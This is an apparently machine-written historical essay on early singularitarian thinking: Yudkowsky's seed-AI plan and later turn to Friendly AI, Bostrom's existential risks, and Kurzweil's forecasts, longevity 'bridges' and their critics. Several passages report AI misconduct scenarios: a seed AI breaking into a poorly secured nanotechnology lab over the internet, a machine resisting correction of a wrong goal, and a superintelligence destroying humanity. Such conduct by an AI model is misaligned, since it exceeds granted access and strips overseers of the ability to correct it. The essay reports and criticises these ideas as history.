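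He thought that a mind was too complex for any single team, so he proposed to spread the work:

1. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, called Aicore, and a new programming language, called Flare.
2. Programmers would use early versions to find bugs and cut the cost of software. Yudkowsky considered source code the natural habitat of AI, because humans have no part of the brain adapted to reading it.
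3. The savings would attract companies, and an industry would grow up around the architecture, as one had around the free operating system Linux. It would supply improvements and computing power.
4. A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the final seed AI project and run it on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would start the work, with $300,000 on hand to keep it going for three years. That would pay for two programmers, who he admitted were unlikely to bring about the singularity. His best evidence that a seed AI could work was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced new ideas in games and chip design. This evidence was weak, because Eurisko had never come near human intelligence and Yudkowsky knew it only from Lenat's papers, as its source code was not available.

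The target date was a deadline rather than a forecast. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices joining a mind to a computer | 2020 |
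| People with brains modified in childhood, now old enough to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for nearly everyone | 2060 |

On these figures, nanotechnology would come at least ten years before AI. Yudkowsky expected armies to turn nanotechnology into weapons that could destroy humanity, so he thought AI had to come by 2010, and that 2005 would be safer. He thought this was barely possible, because money and programmers could speed up AI quite easily. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology, and he thought it could not catch up.

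Yudkowsky ranked AI ahead of enhancing human intelligence, even though he expected the first re-engineered adults five years before AI. He had given his reasons in a reply on the Extropians' list in 1998. He trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs, and he thought the first enhanced people would just build an AI, because "it's easier to design a new mind than untangle an evolved one". In the Plan he added that many of the stronger enhancements would need tiny machines working inside the brain. These would be much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first.

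That last point also counts against Drexler's hope of curing ageing with cell repair machines. If Yudkowsky was right about the order, people would have to survive a nanotechnological war before those machines could treat them.

Yudkowsky gave little weight to public consent. He wanted singularitarians to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and he suggested the project might have to move to Australia or China. In an August 1999 message, he had imagined a seed AI getting into a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory over the internet, after which "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". He added, "Or at least that's the idea." He was partly joking, but he offered this as reassurance.

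### Two reasons for haste

Yudkowsky wrote under the heading "Apotheosis", "Every day, 150,000 humans die." He listed death and old age among the evils he was working to stop, along with poverty, torture and child abuse. Under "Solidarity", he argued against delay because waiting a generation would leave humanity with the same choice, while many people alive when he wrote would face "certain death by old age". His four grandparents were still alive, and he wanted to keep them alive.

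Other singularitarians argued similarly. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, its editor, Gordon Worley, wanted the singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible" because it would save millions of people from "an empty death". He expected people to be able to live forever afterwards, or to die after a while if they wanted to.

But Yudkowsky's main reason for haste was humanity's survival. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an old message in which he says that, from an altruistic perspective, he doesn't care whether the singularity comes now or in ten thousand years. He was in a hurry because each year of waiting gave humanity another chance to destroy itself. He put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30 per cent, and expected nanotechnological war before 2015 and a seed AI in 2020.

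The two reasons are hard to reconcile. Someone who cares about each of the 150,000 daily deaths can't be indifferent between now and ten thousand years from now. The reasons also lead to different advice if nanotechnology develops slowly. The daily deaths would still be a reason to hurry, but the fear of extinction would not, because the danger from nanotechnology would be less pressing. If AI is itself the greatest danger, the fear of extinction becomes a reason to go slowly.

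Nanotechnology developed more slowly than he predicted. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile essay, lists his nanotechnology forecast among his failed predictions, along with a statement that the institute would probably build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010. His estimates for AI have held up better than those for nanotechnology, but the plan depended on the gap between the two.

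Yudkowsky did not think the promise of longer life would win over the public. In the Plan he advised against holding out "a big carrot, like eternal life or infinite wealth" to people who disliked technology, because they would consider such things unnatural. He preferred to appeal to their wish to heal the world.

### The Singularity Institute and SL4

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. He had written that he was "extremely reluctant" to be the founder and that the job needed someone with charisma and a talent for organising. He took the title of research fellow.

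As its name suggests, the institute was founded to build AI. It aimed to create a superintelligence quickly, though it later became known for warning about superintelligence. Yudkowsky soon set aside the original plan for an open-source project and a new industry, keeping it in reserve. He thought he now understood seed AI well enough for a private team to build it in three stages with fewer resources.

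The discussion moved to a new mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four". The name came from Yudkowsky's scale for how much future technology a person could contemplate calmly. Level two included medical immortality and exploring the planets, level three included uploading and advanced nanotechnology, and level four was the singularity and whatever came after it. The list was for people already comfortable with level four. Most biologists of the time would have called a cure for ageing fantasy, but the list's members took it for granted, along with more radical ideas.

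Worley's FAQ, which refers readers with further questions to SL4 or the Extropians, shows the group partway through its change of mind. Worley thought an AI built immediately would very probably be "unFriendly, dumb, or evil". He expected the danger to decrease within a few years because the research that brought the singularity closer would also make it safer. But research that makes a machine more capable doesn't necessarily help anyone control its goals, and Worley gave no reason to think capability and control would advance together.

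### The belief that a smarter machine would be good

Yudkowsky had at first assumed that a superintelligence would not need to be controlled. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), one of several essays about his early mistakes, he recalls someone asking him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. He saw the question as a refusal to value intelligence properly. His own ethics depended on his ability to reason, and nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

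By 1997 he had an argument meant to convince people who did not share that intuition. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same and no action is better than another, so this possibility has no bearing on what to do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is. Philosophers have failed to find it for 2,500 years, which suggests that the problem is too hard for humans and that solving it requires a superintelligence.

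This gave him an answer to the objection that the machine might wipe out humanity. He thought that if it did so because that was the right thing to do, nobody should complain, and that if there was no right thing to do, building the machine could not be wrong.

The first step is sound, since an outcome that is the same whatever one does gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. The mistake comes later, when Yudkowsky assumed that any consideration able to compel an arbitrary mind would be what humans mean by "right". He overlooked that a machine might kill everyone in pursuit of some other goal, and that this would still be wrong. Bostrom had described such a machine in the 1998 debate, the one that turned the universe into park benches.

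Yudkowsky warns that he is working from memory and that his present views may colour his account. The Principles largely support it. He wrote under "Apotheosis" that if superintelligences broke people up "into spare atoms", they might be right to do so, and that people who understood the issues as well as the machines did would agree. He wrote under "Solidarity" that even a singularity certain to exterminate humanity "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. On the same page, he also expressed the hope of keeping his grandparents alive.

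### Friendly AI and the decision to stop

Yudkowsky changed his mind first about what the machine needed and later about whether to go on building it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published by the institute, records the first change. In it, he treats an AI's benevolence as a separate problem that its designers have to solve. Much of his answer concerns how far an AI's psychology would differ from a human one. He argues that evolution made people selfish and quick to resent control, and that an AI would have such traits only if its design or training produced them.

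For the same reason, an AI would not be kind by default either. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a machine that treated its present goals as an imperfect attempt at the right ones. If the programmers corrected it, it would take the correction as information about what they had meant and would have no reason to resist. The weakness is that the programmers have to get this part right the first time, because a machine that was certain of a wrong goal would have a reason to stop them from changing it.

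In 2001 he was still in a hurry. In the April revision of the Principles, he said it was "probably true" that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, and doubted only whether its ethics would look like kindness to humans. He later said that he had accepted Friendly AI as something to consider but had not really believed he could fail.

The second stage came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes looking back at his 1997 proposals and seeing what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had never been close to running such a program, but he thought it was bad enough that he had "proposed and intended" to build one. He decided to stop and to say openly that he did not know how to build an AI safely. He found this hard to admit because other researchers respected people who had code to show or claimed to be ready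 to write some.

He also rejected an argument he had often used himself, that if careful researchers slow down, careless ones will finish first. He thought people who say this find it easy to imagine a rival winning and much harder to imagine making a mistake that kills six billion people. This may explain why the argument appeals to researchers, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. In a comment on the essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued against stopping on practical grounds. Legg expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. He also suspected that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that arriving sooner is pointless unless the plan leads somewhere good.

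Legg's prediction and the reply can both be right, since the prediction concerns who will build AGI first and the reply concerns what happens when they do. If so, the careless group would have a dangerous machine before the careful group had a safe one. The institute responded by continuing to work on the theory, and its reluctance to build anything in the meantime later became part of its quarrel with Ben Goertzel.

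Yudkowsky did not go back to human enhancement as a safer route. A reader of the essay quotes him in December 2002 saying that he would welcome such research if someone provided at least $100 million a year and solved the legal problems with the American drug regulator. He wrote that nobody was offering this, and that meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". His objection in 1998 had been different: he trusted humans less than machines.

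In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as a goal for an AI. Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* summarises it as designing an AI to pursue what people would want under ideal conditions of knowledge and morality. Yudkowsky illustrates volition with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He wants box A in one sense and box B in another, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

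The proposal applies this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they hoped to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to write their own morality into the machine, because they might be mistaken and because other groups would have reason to fight them for control. In 1997 he had expected a superintelligence to discover what was right without help, but now he wanted it to start from what humans care about.

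The proposal also changes the link between AI and longer life, because the machine would end ageing only if people would want this on reflection, not because programmers had given it that aim. Yudkowsky plainly expected that people would want it. But a Buddhist monk, a Catholic bishop and an Extropian may disagree about death even on reflection, and he could not show that they would agree.

### Bostrom and existential risk

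Nick Bostrom reached similar conclusions but had no earlier plan to retract. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, published in the World Transhumanist Association's Journal of Evolution and Technology, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential.

The definition includes a transhumanist idea. Bostrom measured humanity's potential partly by whether it could develop into something posthuman, with abilities far beyond ours. He divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", a posthuman world emerges but realises only a narrow part of what was possible. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value. A peaceful world could therefore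 count as an existential disaster if people continued forever to live normal lifespans and die of old age. A reader who sees nothing wrong with the present human condition can accept Bostrom's concern about extinction and reject this part of the definition.

He included a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible bangs. Its makers might ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The example works like his park benches of 1998, except that somebody might actually give a machine this goal. He tentatively ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely bang, so he shared the fear behind Yudkowsky's deadline.

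Yudkowsky had told singularitarians to leave other people's technologies alone. Bostrom, by contrast, recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that offered protection. He doubted that anyone could prevent a profitable technology altogether, but thought people could affect the order in which technologies arrived. Under this approach, it mattered whether AI came before or after the means to control it, but a date such as 2010 did not matter in itself.

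Neither man gave up the goal of ending involuntary death. In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could give people indefinitely long lives by reversing ageing or by uploading them, but he also warned of what would happen if its makers gave it the wrong goals. That year he also wrote "Astronomical Waste", about what is lost when technological development is delayed. In 2005 he published a fable in which ageing is a dragon that eats thousands of people every day until humanity decides to kill it.

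In January 2002, the year he decided to stop, Yudkowsky (2002) asked in *Singularity Fun Theory*, "Will eternal life be boring?", a version of Vinge's worry about the repeating tape loop. He later tired of the word "singularity" and tells visitors to his website to "forget the word", which he thinks has picked up unsavoury associations, but the site still carries his argument that life is good at any age. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he wrote that he had once thought first of low intelligence when he considered people's misfortunes, but now thought first of "death and old age". *Varieties of doom*, a later essay on the ways AI could go wrong, describes LessWrong as driven by the quest to defeat death. It introduces the point with a passage from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel in which people of the far future won't tell their children about death until the children are old enough to bear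 it.

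## Kurzweil's forecasts and his plan for living to see them, 1990 to 2026

Yudkowsky chose 2010 as the target date for AI by asking how soon humanity needed it, whereas Ray Kurzweil calculated his dates from the price of computers. Kurzweil had built reading machines for blind people, speech recognition software and music synthesisers, and he took up forecasting to decide which inventions to work on. Kurzweil (2010) explains in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that most inventions fail because they come too early or too late, so he began collecting data on how fast technology improves.

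Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave 2029 as the date for human-level machine intelligence, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and his books on health are largely about how someone his age could live that long.

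### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, rather than the hundred years that most people expect. He attributes this acceleration to feedback, in which people build each generation of technology with the tools of the last, so better tools make the next ones come sooner. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones.

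In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off as it nears its limits. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes much smaller or cheaper, they had a strong reason to develop transistors, which began an S-curve of their own. Kurzweil argues that these successive S-curves together produce exponential growth, which continues after each technology levels off.

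Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 American census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. The machines belong to five successive technologies, and Moore's law, which describes the shrinking of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but his data curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

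He also put the argument into equations. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which has the solution

W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the starting stock and the c's are constants. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, like money at compound interest.

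Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power, dW/dt = c₂NV, and the solution becomes

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. It appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. The 2001 essay applies the term "double exponential" to a formula that works out to an exponential of t², whose growth rate also rises, but much more slowly.

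The result depends mostly on the assumption that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, which is the case φ = 1 in Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge. If doubling the knowledge less than doubles the computing power, so that V = c₁W^b with b below 1, the first model produces growth slower than any exponential. The second produces an ordinary exponential, and only while spending keeps rising exponentially. Hanson's 1998 objection that people make the easy improvements first amounts to the claim that b is below 1.

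Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. They often do, but his equations leave out the increasing difficulty of finding new innovations and set no upper limit on growth. The model shows how exponential growth could sustain itself, but Kurzweil has to rely on his historical data to show that it does.

He also considers still faster growth, where φ is above 1 and knowledge becomes infinite on a particular date, but rejects it because matter and energy are finite. He therefore uses "singularity" to mean growth too fast for unaided people to follow, not a mathematical singularity.

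### From the price of computing to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century data:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. To find out when S would match a brain, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The curve reaches that level around 2023. In 2005 he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ for a machine that reproduces what each brain region does, and gave 10¹⁹ for one that simulates every neuron and connection in detail. The curve is so steep by then that a tenfold error moves the date by only about three years.

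Kurzweil expected affordable hardware in 2023, which left six years to finish the software by 2029. He accepted that computing power alone would not produce intelligence, and his preferred source of software was the brain. Researchers would scan it in increasing detail and copy its methods. By about 2030, they would scan it with robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries. He thought this was manageable because the genome, which contains the brain's initial design, holds only about 100 million bytes once repetition is removed. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasoning about the pace, which was that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and that working models followed soon after the data.

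The argument for 2045 uses the same price curve. In AI Impacts' reconstruction it runs roughly as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶, so people will be building the equivalent of humanity's brainpower every year.
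4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. The change in the early 2030s will not be profound enough to count as the singularity, but the change in the mid-2040s will be.

The last step, which fixes the date, is a judgement rather than a calculation. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why adding a whole humanity's worth of computing each year would not already transform the world. A billion times that amount might serve as an upper bound, by which something drastic must surely have happened. The appendix to the same book also says the price in step 4 will be reached in 2049, a few years after the singularity it is supposed to bring about. Kurzweil argues that software will improve quickly, but he never compares its progress with that of hardware in years, so his argument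 can't show that the two will be ready together.

### What he had kept and changed by 2026

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines the singularity as the point when people merge with AI by connecting their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud", and he still expects it around 2045. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he stood by 2029 as the date for a machine that can do anything a person can do, though he thought it would probably come sooner. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) that he still held to these forecasts.

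The reasoning behind the dates has changed more than the dates have.

| | Earlier position | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029, probably sooner |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| Growth in computing per dollar | Double exponential | "An absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic graph |
| Calculations per second needed to match a person | 2 × 10¹⁶ (2001) or 10¹⁶ (2005) | "About a trillion", or 10¹² |
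| Gain in intelligence from merging | A billionfold, in a statement that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes | Millions of times |

A straight line on a logarithmic graph means ordinary exponential growth, so Kurzweil's description of the data no longer includes the second level of growth, in which the exponential rate itself increases. His own figures show that exponential growth continued without this acceleration. *The Singularity is Nearer* reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen months. But the formula he published in 2001 implies an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023.

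The lower estimate for the brain more than makes up for the shortfall. Kurzweil told Science Friday that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second, so a trillion would cost less than ten dollars. If a person's abilities required only a trillion, the hardware would have been affordable years ago, and the price of computing would no longer be a reason to expect AGI in 2029 in particular. He was speaking loosely on the radio and may have meant a trillion per dollar. In any case, the requirement doesn't determine the date, since it can fall ten-thousandfold without the date changing.

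### Three bridges

Kurzweil's interest in health began with his family. His father died of heart disease at 58, and doctors diagnosed Kurzweil with type 2 diabetes at 35. He thought the standard treatment made him worse, so he designed a programme of diet, exercise and supplements, and reported that it removed his symptoms. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

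The book describes three bridges, each of which should keep the reader alive until the next is available. The first is medicine that already exists, including diet, exercise, supplements, and early tests for heart disease and cancer. The second is biotechnology, which would let doctors switch genes on and off, regrow tissues and block the processes that cause disease and ageing. The third combines nanotechnology with AI. Microscopic robots in the bloodstream would destroy pathogens and repair cells, as Drexler had proposed, and machines more intelligent than people would help to design them. Kurzweil later added a fourth bridge, backup copies of the mind.

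The bridges link the length of a person's life to the price of computing. If AGI comes in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, someone who was fifty in 2004 might live to see both by staying healthy, but might die a few years too soon if careless. On this view, the years that keep a person alive until then are worth far more than any others, whereas a year of life is normally given the same value whenever it comes.

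Suppose a strict regimen raises someone's chance of living to the critical date by 5 percentage points, the technology has a 10 per cent chance of working by then, and it would add a thousand years of life. The regimen then adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000, or five expected years, on top of any ordinary benefit. Even someone who strongly doubts Kurzweil's dates would seem to have a reason to follow his advice.

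The weak point is the 5 per cent. Exercising, not smoking and treating high blood pressure do lengthen lives, and the argument supports all three, but Kurzweil went much further. In 2005 he was taking about 250 supplements a day and having several intravenous treatments a week, though he later cut the number of supplements considerably. Nobody has shown in a trial that such a combination makes people live longer, and a harmful supplement would lower a person's chance of reaching the date. His evidence was a set of tests at Grossman's clinic, which put his biological age at about 40 when he was 56. The economist John Quiggin was not convinced, observing in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) that Kurzweil, then 57, looked to be in his early fifties on the book's dust jacket.

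The second bridge depends on Kurzweil's claim that medicine as a whole has become an information technology, because he believes that the law of accelerating returns applies only to such technologies. He says in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that medicine progressed linearly when it relied on accidental discoveries, and that it became an information technology once scientists had the genome and could design and test treatments on computers. In his 2024 book he adds that the cost of sequencing a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent. He now predicts from such trends that longevity escape velocity will arrive in about 2032.

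Cheap sequencing has made biological data abundant, but repairing tissue is a different task. Quiggin wrote in 2005 that several decades of biotechnology had produced nothing to match the effects of penicillin or the contraceptive pill. Kurzweil puts his hopes in simulated trials, and he told Science Friday that Moderna used computers to help choose the design of its Covid vaccine in two days. The vaccine still needed months of human trials before regulators would authorise it, and a treatment meant to add decades of life would take far longer to test.

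Kurzweil himself questioned whether the person at the far end of the bridges would still be him, and he left the question open. In the 2001 essay he imagines that someone scans his brain while he sleeps and creates a "new Ray" in a computer. The original is still there in the morning, so the copy can't be him. He then imagines doctors replacing his brain bit by bit, as in Moravec's procedure, and notices that the result is the same as if they had copied him and destroyed the original. Yet his body replaces its own particles all the time, and he does not think this means he keeps dying.

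Merging with AI, his main hope for the 2040s, faces the same problem. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil defends it as a continuation of what people have always done. He says that AI "did not come from Mars" and that expanding how they think defines humans. The philosopher Susan Schneider replies in the same piece that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". If Schneider is right, someone could complete every stage of Kurzweil's plan and still not survive.

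### Bill Joy and the dangers of AI

Kurzweil's forecasts frightened some of the people who believed them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met him at a conference in 1998 and read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. In April 2000 Joy published the essay "Why the future doesn't need us" in Wired. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He argued that building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organisation, but a small group with the right knowledge might one day release an engineered plague. Joy proposed that humanity give up the research that leads to the most dangerous of these technologies.

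Kurzweil and Joy often appeared together on panels as optimist and pessimist, but Kurzweil says he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the dangers were possible. When a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's fears because self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that this might be a fair estimate at the current rate of progress. But he expected the rate to double every decade, which would fit a hundred years of progress at the current rate into about twenty-five years.

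Kurzweil disagreed with the remedy of a broad ban. In his 2005 book he argued that only a totalitarian state could enforce one, and that the ban would deny treatments to millions of sick people and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. It would also have closed his second and third bridges. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against nanomachines that could reproduce in the wild, and he wanted much more spending on defences.

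Kurzweil's model was the fight against computer viruses, which programmers have never eliminated but have kept under control. But a plague does permanent harm, while an infected computer can be reinstalled. He expected people to put far more effort into responding to deadly threats than they put into software. That seems likely after a first disaster, but the hardest case is a first disaster too large to recover from.

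Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less than they appeared to on the panels, because both thought some knowledge was too dangerous to share freely. In October 2005 they wrote a joint article in the New York Times criticising the American government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

Superintelligence doesn't fit the virus comparison well, because the defenders would be less intelligent than the threat. Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that no purely technical safeguard could contain a greater intelligence. He relied on an open market to make AI reflect human values, as people adopted it step by step and rejected versions that didn't suit them. In 2001 he had written that people would lose the "illusion" that they could unplug the machines, but that superhuman intelligences would appear to ordinary humans as "their transcendent servants" and would need only a trivial part of their capacity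 to serve people. He doesn't explain what would motivate the machines to do so. Yudkowsky, writing in the same year, had already concluded that designers would have to solve that problem deliberately.

Kurzweil regards machines as part of human civilisation, and he expects people to merge with them before controlling them becomes an urgent problem. His own dates make that doubtful. He predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the merger around 2045, so for up to sixteen years people would live alongside machines at least as intelligent as they are without having merged with them.

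His later comments are milder. He told Science Friday that AI needs more guidelines and that the risks deserve attention, but he expected companies to be careful because they would be liable for serious harm. He also said, without giving figures, that they put more effort into avoiding problems than into creating new developments. Liability offers little protection against a disaster that destroys the legal system, though it does discourage harms that a company could be made to pay for.

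### How good is his record?

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the 1999 book. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 127, or 86 per cent. He judged another 17 partly correct and three wrong. Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* notes that others, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, often repeat the 86 per cent figure.

Kurzweil counted predictions as "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a few years, arguing that they were for decades rather than single years. He also interpreted their wording loosely. The book said that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in shirt pockets and small music players worn as pins. It said that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he included cameras and music players among the computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s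 Slippery Futurism* quotes his 2005 statement that "by 2010 computers will disappear" and criticises him for defending such claims by being technically correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked other people to score the same predictions. His *Assessing Kurzweil* divides them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, from a website called Youtopia, assessed them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019.

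| Judges | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | For 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | About a quarter | About two thirds |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. That seems fair, because many of the predictions were specific and unusual, and random guessing would have got far fewer right. But nobody has a good baseline to compare his record with. Some predictions were nearly trivial, such as the one that local roads would still be mostly conventional, and others were likely to be right or wrong together because they all depended on faster chips. Some readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought the volunteers might have marked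 true predictions as false because they didn't know about the latest products.

The kinds of predictions Kurzweil gets wrong matter more for longevity than the percentage he gets wrong. One reader noted that he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his predictions about software were much better. Several of his software predictions for 2009 that had looked wrong, such as useful speech recognition and translation by phone, came true within the following decade. If the pattern holds, he could be right about AGI in 2029 but wrong about when medicine will let him live indefinitely.

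### Three critics of the curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, objected to Kurzweil's exponential curve. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of milestones in the history of life and technology as evidence of acceleration. In "The Singularity Myth" (2006), Modis argued that the first half of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so data from that half can't distinguish the two. When he fitted an S-curve to his milestones, he found that change was fastest at about the present and would then slow. He also thought that such lists give too much weight to recent events, because people remember them in more detail.

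Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve but holds that the series of them continues. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since the series can itself level off. His better argument is that the physical limits are very far away. In the comments under John Q's review, one reader objected that if growth has a limit, anyone who says where it lies is guessing. Tyler Emerson, who then ran the Singularity Institute, replied with the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second, which is 10³⁴ times Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. The reader accepted this as a better argument than pointing to a century of past growth, though a highly speculative one. Even if physics allows that speed, a shortage of money, energy or ideas could end the growth much earlier.

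Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, accepted the hardware trend but doubted that software would keep up. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises an article he wrote in 2011 with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that human-level software needs a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought none of these was likely by 2045. Understanding the brain would require science to accelerate massively, but he expected a "complexity brake", in which progress slows because each discovery about a living system reveals further complications.

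Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book. He also returned to his argument that a fairly small set of instructions in the genome produces the brain's trillions of connections, with a great deal of repetition, so nobody has to understand each connection separately.

Kurzweil's conclusion has since held up better than his argument for it. Researchers have neither scanned a brain with nanobots nor worked out its design in detail, so Allen was right that this route would be slow. But companies took Allen's third route, which he had thought unpromising, and trained very large neural networks on text with huge amounts of computing power. Kurzweil had described something like this in 2001 as one of several possibilities. He wrote that engineers could train massively parallel neural nets to understand language, and that machines would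 then read "all of the world's literature". He treated this as a minor route, but his prediction that computers would be reading on their own in the 2010s was nearly right.

Quiggin's objection was economic. He accepted that computers would keep getting cheaper, but asked what would happen to the rest of the economy. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If the elasticity is below one, people spend less on computing as it gets cheaper. Computing ends up almost free, and growth depends on everything else. If the elasticity is above one, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and each industry it enters begins to improve as fast as chips do. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990.

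He suspected that the elasticity was only slightly above one, because many problems resemble weather forecasting, in which each small improvement takes many times more computing than the last. He concluded in 2005 that the singularity was "still best considered as science fiction", but he didn't rule out very rapid growth. Since then, companies have spent far more on computing as its price has fallen, which suggests an elasticity above one. It is less clear whether other industries are speeding up to match.

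### 2029 seen from late 2026

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. The rules require two-hour text interviews, much longer than most researchers use. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in 2025, and people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

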